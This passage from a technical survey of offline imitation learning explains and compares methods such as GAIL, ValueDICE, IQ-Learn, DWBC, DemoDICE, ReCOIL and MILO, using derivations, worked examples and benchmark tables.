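GAIL's reward depends on the quality of its discriminator. If the discriminator perfectly separates the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, $D$ is close to 1 for everything the learner does, so the reward is always close to 0 and gives the policy little guidance. A poorly trained discriminator can reward behaviour that is nothing like the expert's. In practice, training alternates small updates to the discriminator and the policy, so neither fully adapts to the other.

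The reward is also unreliable on state-action pairs outside the discriminator's training data, which the policy may visit after an update. With environment access, the next round of rollouts supplies these pairs, and training on them corrects the discriminator. A discriminator trained once on a fixed dataset gets no such correction, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors.

Another problem is that the reward $-\log D$ is never negative. In a task that ends when the robot falls, each extra step can only add reward, so the formula itself favours long runs. A reward of $\log(1-D)$ is never positive, so it favours short runs. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) cites such termination and reward biases as a reason to avoid matching occupancy measures. Its method instead extends behavioural cloning with a condition on the recorded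 transitions.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes adversarial imitation methods as unstable and sensitive to tuning and small implementation details. In its test with one demonstration, GAIL scored 233 on Humanoid, while the expert scored 5,313. Ho and Ermon had matched the expert on the same task with GAIL, though they used different demonstrations and code.

### ValueDICE: removing the rollouts

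Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) reduces the number of rollouts by reusing old ones. It stores the learner's past runs in a replay buffer and trains the discriminator on them. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of earlier policies, so a match no longer guarantees that the current policy behaves like the expert. The learner must still act in the environment.

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, rewrote the objective so that it needs no samples from the learner at all. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

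$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the learner's own pairs, which only rollouts can supply. The first step is to replace the unknown ratio with a function $x(s,a)$ that the method can learn. A standard identity, the Donsker-Varadhan representation, gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = \min_x \; \log \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

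The minimum is at $x = \log(d_\pi/d_E)$, plus any constant. When the constant is zero, the first term is $\log 1 = 0$ and the second is the negative of the divergence.

The second term still averages over the learner's pairs. To remove it, Kostrikov and colleagues write $x$ as the difference between the values of another function $\nu$ at consecutive steps:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

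where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the learner's action there. Summed over a run with discounting, the terms cancel in pairs:

$$(\nu_0 - \gamma\nu_1) + \gamma(\nu_1 - \gamma\nu_2) + \gamma^2(\nu_2 - \gamma\nu_3) + \cdots = \nu_0.$$

Only the value at the first step remains, and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \log \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma \mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0 \sim \pi}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

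The demonstrations supply $s$, $a$, $s'$ and the starting states $s_0$. The objective depends on the policy only through the actions it would choose in $s'$ and $s_0$, which can be computed without the environment. At the optimum, $\nu(s,a)$ is the discounted sum of future log ratios $\log(d_\pi/d_E)$, so it measures how far the learner's later behaviour will depart from the expert's. The policy learns to choose actions for which this sum is small.

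ValueDICE's derivation assumes that $\log(d_\pi/d_E)$ is bounded. If the learner visits a state-action pair that the expert never produces, the ratio is infinite. The method therefore assumes that the expert's behaviour covers the learner's. This assumption fails when a policy drifts into states the expert never visits.

When the environment is available, Kostrikov and colleagues mix a small share of the learner's past runs into the training data, which they say lets the policy learn to return to the expert's path after leaving it. They tested ValueDICE on a ring of states with demonstrations from only three of them, and it learned to move towards the expert's states from everywhere on the ring. No method could learn this from the demonstrations alone, because swapping the effects of the two available actions in an unrecorded state would make the learned action wrong without changing the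 demonstrations.

ValueDICE outperformed behavioural cloning in a purely offline test that used robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine and one demonstration per task.

### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

ValueDICE still trains two networks against each other, which Garg and colleagues point out can fail to converge. They also note that small batches give biased gradients, because the objective takes the logarithm of an average. This bias seems to matter little in practice. Kostrikov and colleagues found that reducing it had a negligible effect, and Garg and colleagues found that an unbiased version performed about the same on LunarLander, a simulated moon landing.

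IQ-Learn avoids the contest by learning a single function $Q(s,a)$, which determines both the policy and a reward. With a finite set of actions,

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and $r$ is the reward for which $\pi_Q$ would be optimal if it also received a bonus for randomness. In GAIL, the policy has to chase a changing reward. Here every change to $Q$ immediately changes both, so the method only has to maximise

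$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The function $\phi$ determines which distance between occupancy measures the method minimises. Garg and colleagues mainly used $\phi(r) = r - r^2/4\alpha$, which penalises large rewards. As in ValueDICE, the terms for the learner's behaviour cancel along each trajectory, leaving only a term that depends on the starting states.

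The online and offline versions estimate this last term differently. For any policy, $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ equals the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ over the states the policy visits. The online version computes this average from a mixture of the learner's runs and the demonstrations. The offline version uses the demonstrations alone, and the loss to minimise simplifies to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

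The definitions above give $Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log \pi_Q(a \mid s)$, so the first term is the log loss of behavioural cloning. The second term is a regulariser that keeps the implied rewards small.

If $Q$ is a table and the demonstration never repeats a state, the regulariser does not constrain the policy. Adding a constant to every $Q$ value in one state changes $V$ there but not the policy. For any policy, one can choose these constants, working backwards from the end of the demonstration, so that every recorded reward is zero. The regulariser can affect the policy only when states repeat or when the $Q$ values share network parameters.

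Garg and colleagues tested the offline version on three small tasks, using 1 to 15 demonstrations. It clearly outperformed behavioral cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods on all three. With a single demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and came close on CartPole. The method's high scores on MuJoCo robots came from the online version, so they are not evidence about offline imitation.

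### The missing term for unseen states

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked in *Rethinking ValueDice* how an offline method could beat behavioral cloning, given that none can do so by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They found that the offline loss does not involve states outside the recordings.

In one example, a building has rooms A, B and C and a side room U, each with a left and a right door. The expert takes the left door from A to B, from B to C, and from C back into C. The right door of B leads to U. One door of U leads to C and the other back into U. The only demonstration is A, B, C, C.

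Write $\nu_\pi(s)$ for the average of $\nu(s,a)$ over the learner's actions in $s$. ValueDICE treats every recorded state as a possible starting state, so its offline objective for this demonstration is

$$\log \tfrac{1}{3}\Big[e^{\nu(A,\text{left}) - \gamma\nu_\pi(B)} + e^{\nu(B,\text{left}) - \gamma\nu_\pi(C)} + e^{\nu(C,\text{left}) - \gamma\nu_\pi(C)}\Big] - \tfrac{1-\gamma}{3}\big[\nu_\pi(A) + \nu_\pi(B) + \nu_\pi(C)\big].$$

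The objective contains neither $\nu$ nor $\pi$ for room U. It includes the value of going right in B, but nothing links that value to U, because the recording doesn't show where that door leads. The policy could therefore choose either door in U without changing the objective. GAIL would eventually enter U by mistake during a rollout, try both doors, and learn that one leads back to the expert's states.

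Methods that run the policy during training fit Kostrikov and colleagues' description of distribution matching as robust to distribution shift. *SR-Reward* (2025) repeats this description for a group of methods that includes ValueDICE, but offline, ValueDICE has no more information about U than behavioural cloning does.

### When cloning is the optimal solution

Li and colleagues proved two results for tasks with finitely many states. The first is that a policy that copies every recorded action is optimal when $\gamma = 0$, which makes the objective ignore everything after the current action. Setting $\nu = 0$ everywhere gives the objective the value 0, so its minimum over $\nu$ is never above 0 for any policy. For the cloned policy, the objective is the logarithm of an average of exponentials minus the average of the same numbers, which is never negative. Its minimum is therefore 0, the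 highest value any policy can reach.

The second result accounts for later steps but measures the distance between occupancy measures by the sum of absolute differences instead of the KL divergence. It requires one demonstration, a deterministic expert, a fixed number of steps, and a learner that acts at random in every state the demonstration misses. Under these conditions, the cloned policy is again optimal.

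The requirement about missing states is important. Suppose the learner copies the expert in A and C but goes right in B with probability 0.1. Its occupancy differs from the expert's by 0, 0.2 and 0.2 at the first three steps. At the fourth step, the difference is 0 if the learner takes the door from U to C, for a total of 0.4, and 0.2 if it takes the door back to U, for a total of 0.6. A learner with a map of the building that matched occupancy measures would therefore choose the door to C. An offline learner has no map, so it cannot compute these totals. The theorem removes this choice by fixing the policy in U beforehand.

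Neither theorem covers ValueDICE as engineers use it, with the KL divergence and $\gamma = 0.99$. Li and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold in that setting but call it technically hard to prove. Their experiments support it indirectly, since ValueDICE could outperform plain cloning even with $\gamma = 0$, so its advantage did not depend on accounting for future rewards. They also cite an earlier argument by Swamy and colleagues that the two methods should lose similar amounts of return even with unlimited data.

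### Weight decay and a single demonstration

If ValueDICE has no additional information, something else must explain why it outperforms behavioral cloning with one demonstration. Li and colleagues reproduced the comparison and found that cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a typical sign of overfitting. They added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters. Even a small amount made cloning perform as well as ValueDICE and nearly as well as the expert.

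ValueDICE included a regulariser that keeps the rows of the policy network's weight matrices roughly perpendicular. Without it, ValueDICE performed poorly.

Besides using weight decay, Li and colleagues changed the type of policy that cloning trained. Kostrikov and colleagues had trained a stochastic policy that learned its own variance. They gave it the same regulariser as ValueDICE's policy, and it still did worse. Li and colleagues instead trained a deterministic policy with squared error, because they found that learning the variance in the same network hurt cloning badly. Their runs with and without weight decay isolate its effect, but the improvement over the original baseline comes from both changes.

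Choosing the amount of regularisation is also hard offline. Li and colleagues saw the decline during training because they could run the policy in the simulator. IQ-Learn also has a setting whose best value differed between environments. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) criticises most earlier work on offline reinforcement learning for tuning settings in the evaluation environment, which an engineer with only recordings cannot do. Held-out error is an imperfect substitute for testing in the environment.

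### Complete and subsampled demonstrations

ValueDICE's good results also depended on complete demonstrations. When Li and colleagues gave it ten demonstrations subsampled to about every twentieth step, it failed on the MuJoCo tasks, even though it could now run its policy in the environment. DAC succeeded with the same data. Both methods match occupancy measures, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. Unlike ValueDICE, DAC computes its learning targets from a slowly changing copy of its value network, which helps prevent the estimates from diverging.

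With complete demonstrations, access to the environment made little difference to ValueDICE's learning curves. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method succeeds because it is similar to behavioral cloning. The subsampling test shows that ValueDICE can fail to learn from rollouts even when they are available. Because the learner had access to the environment, the test does not show directly how the method behaves offline.

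Subsampling also affects comparisons with cloning. It removes states that the policy will certainly meet, so cloning must extrapolate to them, while a method with rollouts can learn how to act in them. According to Li and colleagues, this explains why cloning did so badly in Ho and Ermon's experiments. Garg and colleagues subsampled their offline demonstrations too, keeping every twentieth step on CartPole and Acrobot and every fifth on LunarLander, so we can't infer from their results how the methods compare on complete demonstrations.

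### What the MuJoCo benchmarks can show

Spencer and colleagues argued that the standard benchmarks are easy because the learner can represent the expert's policy. Li and colleagues add that they are also easy because the MuJoCo robots move almost deterministically and every run starts from nearly the same position. A policy that copies one complete demonstration exactly would then repeat that run and never reach an unfamiliar state.

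For deterministic tasks with finitely many states, the expected shortfall of cloning from $N$ demonstrations is at most about $|S|H/N$, compared with $|S|H^2/N$ in general. The factor $|S|$ reflects the number of possible starting states, so the shortfall is smaller when there are few of them.

This argument does not fully apply to MuJoCo, because its actions are continuous and small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially even in deterministic systems. The good results of regularised cloning show that these particular robots tolerate small errors around the recorded run, but not that the policy could recover from a push.

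High scores on these tasks are therefore poor evidence that a method trains a policy to recover. Li and colleagues call for benchmarks with random transitions and varied starting states. They note that even the large studies of design choices in adversarial methods mainly used the existing MuJoCo tasks.

### How far the reduction goes

A tabular policy has a separate entry for each state, so training on the recorded states A, B and C does not change its action in the unrecorded state U. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so any update for A, B or C can also change the action in U. Two losses with the same optimum on the recorded states can therefore produce networks that act differently in U.

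Offline adversarial methods can still do better than cloning in practice, as IQ-Learn did on its three tasks, but the advantage would come from how the network generalises. A regulariser that favours smooth policies will help if the right action in U resembles the one in B and do harm if it is the opposite, and there is no way to tell from the demonstrations which case applies.

The reduction also assumes that the recordings contain only expert behaviour. Methods such as DemoDICE and ReCOIL add recordings of other behaviour, which may include a run through U. If they do, a policy trained with the same kind of objective can learn which door leads back.

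### The dispute over energy-based imitation

Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, tried a different way to use information about states without rollouts. Their method, EDM, uses the fact that a policy network's outputs contain one unused number per state. The network gives a score $f(s,a)$ to each action, and the policy is

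$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{f(s,a')}}.$$

Adding the same constant to all scores in a state does not change the policy. EDM uses this freedom to let the scores also define a model of how often each state occurs,

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_a e^{f(s,a)},$$

where $Z$ makes the values add up to 1. Training minimises the log loss of cloning plus a second term that makes the recorded states probable under $\rho$. To compute the second term, the method generates artificial states from the model and compares them with the recorded ones.

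Jarrett and colleagues tested EDM on four simulated tasks with 1 to 15 demonstrations, repeating each test 50 times. EDM matched or outperformed cloning, ValueDICE and two other methods, with the largest gains when demonstrations were few. On hospital records, it correctly predicted which of four treatment options doctors chose in 72.0% of cases, compared with 70.7% for ValueDICE and 69.6% for cloning. The hospital test measures agreement with doctors on recorded patients, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform in states that its own treatments would produce.

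Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that $\rho$ may be unrelated to the states the policy would visit, because $\rho$ is defined without reference to the environment's dynamics. Jarrett and colleagues had already conceded much of this, writing that the policy and the state model are linked only through shared parameters and that samples from such a model "can only be so useful".

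Jarrett and colleagues maintain that EDM's second term adds no bias, because it only uses the free constant. Swamy and colleagues disagree, and constructed examples in which EDM learns the wrong policy but cloning would learn the right one.

For example, suppose an expert spends 80% of the time in state 1 and 20% in state 2, and chooses randomly between two actions with equal probability in both states. Suppose also that the network learns a score only for the first action and the second score is fixed at 0, as is common for choices between two options. With unlimited data, cloning learns the correct probability of 0.5 in both states. EDM has to raise the score in state 1 to make that state more probable, and lower it in state 2. It then chooses the first action with probability 0.62 in state 1 and 0.29 in state 2.

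The conflict disappears if the network is flexible enough and scores each action separately, as Jarrett and colleagues assume. But then the second term no longer affects the best policy on the recorded states, so EDM's gains with few demonstrations are best explained as regularisation, much like the effect of weight decay.

### A comparison under perturbed inputs

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared cloning and offline adversarial imitation on real driving data. They trained three models on recordings from road junctions in Ingolstadt to predict the next 20 steps of a car's path. Two of them, a plain network and a transformer, used cloning. The third had the same design as the plain network but added a discriminator that compared its predicted paths with the recorded ones.

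The models then made predictions live in a test car, without controlling it. On normal inputs, all three were off by less than 0.1 metres. The test altered each of the 97 input numbers by up to 0.05, in whatever direction increased the error most. The table shows how much the error at the end of the predicted path increased under the stronger of the two attacks.

| Added final error (metres) | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 |
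|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, plain network | 5.2 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Cloning, transformer | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Cloning loss plus discriminator | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Adding the discriminator made the plain network worse at the first junction, left it about the same at the second and improved it slightly at the third. Mohan and colleagues conclude that offline adversarial training does not consistently improve robustness.

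This fits Li and colleagues' argument, since the discriminator only scored predictions made from recorded states. But worst-case changes to the inputs differ from drift because they can produce combinations of values that no real car would encounter. The same change of 0.05 is also tiny for a distance in metres but large for lane curvature. Because the models never steered, the test also couldn't measure whether they would recover from their own errors.

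## Adding imperfect demonstrations to the training data

Recordings of worse drivers can contain information that the expert's recordings lack. On the three-state road, the expert never leaves the centre, so no expert recording shows that turning at the edge brings the car back. A clumsy driver often ends up at the edge and sometimes turns there, so its recordings can show the recovery. Such recordings can come from past experiments or older controllers, and they usually far outnumber the expert's.

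Extra recordings can help in two ways. They may contain good actions in states the expert never visited, which the learner can copy. They also show where actions lead, whether the actions were good or bad. A learner that knows these transitions can work out that turning at the edge is right, even if most of the recorded drivers went straight. In both cases, the learner has no rewards or quality labels that identify the good recordings.

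### The coverage condition

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, state what the extra data must contain for their method, MILO. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the share of the extra data that consists of the pair $(s,a)$. The condition is

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d_E(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)} < \infty.$$

The extra data must therefore include every state-action pair that the expert produces. Chang and colleagues call this partial coverage; full coverage would require every pair that any policy could reach. The expert on the three-state road produces only the pair (centre, straight). If a quarter of the extra records show that pair, $C = 4$, and if none do, $C$ is infinite.

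The extra data must include pairs that the demonstrations already contain because, in the theory, they provide precise knowledge of the transitions along the expert's path, which lets the learner find a policy that stays on it. A policy that slips to the edge also needs data from there, but a dataset can satisfy the condition without any such data or any examples of recovery.

With continuous states, exact pairs rarely repeat and $C$ is often infinite, so Chang and colleagues instead compare features of the pairs, such as position and speed. The extra data must vary in every direction of feature space in which the expert's data vary.

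### Weighting actions by how expert they look

If we pool all the recordings and clone them, the policy learns the average behaviour of everyone in the data. Weighted cloning multiplies the log loss of each recorded action by a weight $w(s,a)$, so better actions count more. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) introduced discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), which takes the weights from a discriminator $d(s,a)$.

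Ordinary training would push $d$ towards 1 for the expert's records and 0 for all the others, including the good ones. DWBC instead treats the extra data as unlabelled and assumes that a share $\eta$ of it is expert behaviour. The discriminator minimises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[-\log(1-d)].$$

The last term subtracts the penalty for expert behaviour within the extra data. If $d$ depends only on the state and action, the minimum is at $d = \eta\, d_E/\rho$. Engineers have to choose $\eta$ themselves, and when it is correct, this value of $d$ is the probability that a record of that state-action pair in the extra data came from the expert.

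An extra record then gets the weight $1/(1-d)$, and an expert record gets a constant minus $\eta/(d(1-d))$. Xu and colleagues keep $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights of extra records range from 1.1 to 10. The extra record rated best can therefore count up to nine times as much as the one rated worst, but DWBC never discards any of them completely.

Suppose the extra data contain 100 visits to the edge of the three-state road. The learner turns by mistake in the centre with probability 0.01, as before, and learns how to behave at the edge from these visits. If the policy is a table, its probability of turning at the edge is the weight of the visits with a turn divided by the total weight of all 100 visits.

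| Records at the edge | Weight of a turn : weight of going straight | Learned probability of turning | Discounted return (expert: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns, 80 straight | 1 : 1 | 0.20 | 56 |
| 20 turns, 80 straight | 9 : 1 | 0.69 | 77 |
| 20 turns, 80 straight | 1 : 9 | 0.03 | 51 |
| 0 turns, 100 straight | Any positive weights | 0 | 51 |

Good weights recover much of the lost return if the data contain turns, but weighting has no effect if the data contain none, because it only changes the relative influence of actions recorded in the same state. Setting all the weights at the edge to zero would leave the learner with no data there.

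The discriminator may also fail to recognise the turns. The expert never visits the edge, so $d_E$ is zero for both actions there and the ideal discriminator gives them equal weight, as in the first row. A neural network may do worse, mistaking bad data for good by giving more weight to going straight at the edge because the expert always goes straight elsewhere, as in the third row.

DWBC partly addresses this by giving the discriminator the policy's own log probability of the action as an extra input. Xu and colleagues consider a case where the expert records come from the ends of runs and the extra records from the beginnings. The states then differ, but the policy may still assign a high probability to an expert action. The extra input helps only if the policy's prediction in the unfamiliar state is right.

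*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) makes a related criticism, that weighting data by its resemblance to the expert wastes useful data from states the expert did not visit. It proposes weighting actions by their advantage, which is how much better they are than what the current policy would do. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains the policy to move towards the expert's demonstrations and away from those labelled undesirable, but somebody has to identify the undesirable ones first.

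### Tests of DWBC

In one test, Xu and colleagues took 10 expert runs and mixed some of them into 1,000 runs of random actions. They labeled only the remaining expert runs as expert data. The scores are averages over five training runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert.

| Task | Known + hidden expert runs | Cloning, known expert runs only | Cloning, extra data | DemoDICE | DWBC |
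|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7 + 3 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 42.4 | 87.2 |
| Hopper | 1 + 9 | 24.2 | 2.3 | 38.4 | 86.7 |
| Walker2d | 7 + 3 | 93.9 | 1.8 | 105.0 | 106.3 |
| Walker2d | 1 + 9 | 45.8 | 0.4 | 59.6 | 90.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 7 + 3 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 43.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 + 9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Ant | 7 + 3 | 72.7 | 34.2 | 62.2 | 91.3 |
| Ant | 1 + 9 | 11.1 | 31.7 | −63.6 | 25.7 |

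On Hopper, DWBC did almost as well with one known expert run as with seven, so it evidently made use of the hidden ones. This is surprising because, if all runs were equally long, nine hidden runs with a weight of 10 would make up only 7% of the total weight of the extra data. The likely explanation is that a hopping robot that acts at random soon falls, so the random runs are short and share few states with the expert's. HalfCheetah's runs do not end with a fall, and DWBC scored only 3.4 there with one known run, although every method did badly on that task.

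The test also suits DWBC because the extra data consist of two very different kinds of behaviour, and the good kind is the behaviour the learner is meant to imitate. With extra data of many quality levels, DWBC had the best score on only 5 of 12 datasets, compared with 21 of 24 when expert runs were mixed with poor ones. Extra data can also lower performance. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, cloning 70 known expert runs scored 31.0, while DWBC, which also had 1,030 extra runs, scored 5.2, although the cloning scores varied widely between training runs.

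A very uneven ratio of extra data to expert data can distort the weights. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) notes that a discriminator tends to learn a biased boundary when the extra data greatly outnumber the expert data, and adds a regulariser to the discriminator's training to counter this.

DWBC's discriminator can also score other policies on the expert's records without running them, because it takes the policy's log probability as an input. In each of three environments, Xu and colleagues scored nine policies this way and ranked almost every pair correctly. This is promising because offline learners lack good ways to choose between policies, but nine policies from three methods are a small sample.

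### DemoDICE and the pull towards the data

DemoDICE takes into account where actions lead. It looks for the policy whose occupancy measure minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_D),$$

where $d_D$ is the distribution of all the recordings. The first term rewards imitation of the expert. The second is a regulariser that keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, where the data show what happens next, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets its strength. Rearranging the terms turns this into the maximisation of

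$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)}\right] - (1+\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_\pi \,\|\, d_D).$$

The logarithm acts as a reward $r(s,a)$ for behaviour that is more common in the expert's data than in the data as a whole, and a discriminator can estimate it. The policy must also obey the environment's transitions. Including this constraint through a function $\nu(s)$, which acts as the value of a state, gives the ideal weight of each record:

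$$\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)} \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s)}{1+\alpha}\right).$$

The policy then clones the recorded actions with these weights. At the edge of the road, a turn leads to the centre, where $\nu$ is high, so the turn can get more weight than going straight even though the expert produced neither state-action pair. Unlike ValueDICE, which trains two networks against each other, *DemoDICE* (Kim et al., 2022) reduces the problem to a single convex optimisation, which makes training more stable.

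A large $\alpha$ flattens the weights and pulls the policy towards the average of the data. For a single decision, the optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the expert's distribution and that of the full data. Suppose the expert goes straight 99% of the time and the full data do so 50% of the time. The learner then turns by mistake 1% of the time with $\alpha = 0$, 9% with $\alpha = 1$ and 29% with $\alpha = 4$. Rule-breaking in the extra data shifts the policy in the same way, which is consistent with Poole and Lee's finding that methods of this kind often produce misaligned policies.

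*Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that this constraint is too conservative when the extra data are poor, and proposes a looser one. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for DemoDICE's low scores in their tests, but it cannot fully account for them. On the Walker2d data of many quality levels, DemoDICE scored 0.2, while plain cloning of the extra data scored between 33 and 46. A policy that was merely too close to the data should have done about as well as cloning. Poor settings or failed optimisation seem more likely there, so these scores are weak evidence of the best that DemoDICE can do.

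### ReCOIL and datasets that do not overlap

The log ratio in DemoDICE is minus infinity wherever the expert's occupancy is zero. In practice the discriminator's estimate is finite, but in such states it is little more than a guess. ReCOIL, which *Dual RL* (2023) introduced, avoids the problem by comparing two mixtures. One combines the learner's occupancy with the extra data, and the other combines the expert's occupancy with the same extra data:

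$$\beta d_\pi + (1-\beta)\rho \quad \text{and} \quad \beta d_E + (1-\beta)\rho.$$

When the learner's distribution $d_\pi$ and the expert's distribution $d_E$ are each mixed with the extra data, the two mixtures are equal only if $d_\pi = d_E$, so the learner's goal is still to match the expert. Suppose the learner spends 1% of its time at the edge, the expert spends none there, and 30% of the extra data comes from there. Without mixing, the ratio of learner to expert mass at the edge is infinite. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mixtures have 15.5% and 15% of their mass there, so the ratio is 1.03. The method also needs no discriminator.

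*Dual RL* describes this as imitation from arbitrary data without a coverage assumption, where coverage means overlap between the expert's data and the extra data. The ratio is still infinite if the learner reaches a state that neither dataset contains.

### Imitation inside a learned model

MILO uses the extra data only to learn the environment's transitions, so it does not need to decide which recorded actions were good. One clear record of a turn at the edge can be as informative as a hundred. The method has three steps:

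1. Four neural networks with different random starting values learn to predict the next state from the extra data.
2. Each state-action pair gets a penalty $b(s,a)$, equal to the largest disagreement between any two of the networks' predictions.
3. The policy trains by adversarial imitation, with its rollouts taking place in the learned model.

With a cost function $f$ in the role of the discriminator, the objective is

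$$\min_\pi \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat d_\pi}\big[f(s,a) + b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[f(s,a)\big],$$

where $\hat d_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy in the model. In practice, Chang and colleagues add a small cloning loss on the expert's pairs.

The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a car far off the road will jump back to the centre, a policy that drives off the road can look perfect in training. DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) point out in *DITTO* that offline training never corrects such errors, the same problem as with a discriminator trained on a fixed dataset. They quote a bound under which model errors can increase the lost return by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, if the model's transition probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere (in total variation) and rewards are at most 1. With $\gamma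 = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 10 out of a possible 100.

DITTO trains a policy to play Atari games inside a world model. Each practice run starts from a state in the expert's recordings and lasts a fixed number of steps, which limits how far the policy can drift into states the model predicts poorly. The policy earns reward for staying close to the expert's path in the model's internal representation. DITTO outperformed behaviour cloning and a version of GAIL trained inside the same kind of model.

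Penalising uncertainty in this way is called pessimism, because the learner treats poorly recorded actions as worse than the model predicts. MILO's guarantee requires that $\sigma(s,a)$, an estimate of the model's error, is never smaller than the true error. With a penalty of $H\sigma$ (where $\sigma$ is at most 2) and $n$ expert pairs, the shortfall is at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a), 1)\big] + 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

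with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of cost functions. The first term averages the model's error over the expert's pairs only, which is why partial coverage is enough. It vanishes as the extra data grow, leaving a term that is linear in $H$. But it vanishes slowly: at $H = 100$, reducing it to a single step's cost takes an average $\sigma$ of 1 in 80,000.

Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for $\sigma$. All four networks learn from the same records, so they can agree on the same mistake.

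### How MILO's scores depend on the extra data

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots. For each robot, the extra data were a million steps from a policy whose return was between 25% and 66% of the expert's. The expert data for Humanoid were just 100 state-action pairs. On all five robots, MILO beat ValueDICE and behavioral cloning, whether cloning was trained on the expert data alone or on all the data.

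They then repeated the test with extra data from worse policies and from random ones. The worse policies earned about 12% of the expert's return on Hopper and 25% on the other tasks. The table gives MILO's return as a fraction of the expert's.

| Robot | Original extra data | Worse extra data | Random extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
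| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The drop fits the coverage condition, since a worse policy usually visits fewer of the expert's states. But a policy's quality is only a rough measure of its coverage. Data from a policy with about a quarter of the expert's return were enough on Ant but almost useless on HalfCheetah.

The comparison with cloning is less impressive than it looks because Chang and colleagues deliberately picked scattered pairs from many expert runs, which makes the task harder for cloning, as subsampling did in the earlier tests. Their tests of MILO without the penalty are more informative about pessimism. MILO generally did worse without the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d. However, the penalty's weight was 5,000 times as large for Humanoid as for Walker2d, and such a setting is hard to choose offline.

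### What pessimism can guarantee

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, analysed a similar method called PGAP (pessimistic generative adversarial policy optimization). It estimates the transitions from the extra data once, then alternates between improving the policy and choosing the reward on which the policy falls furthest short of the expert. Its pessimism enters through the value of each action at step $h$:

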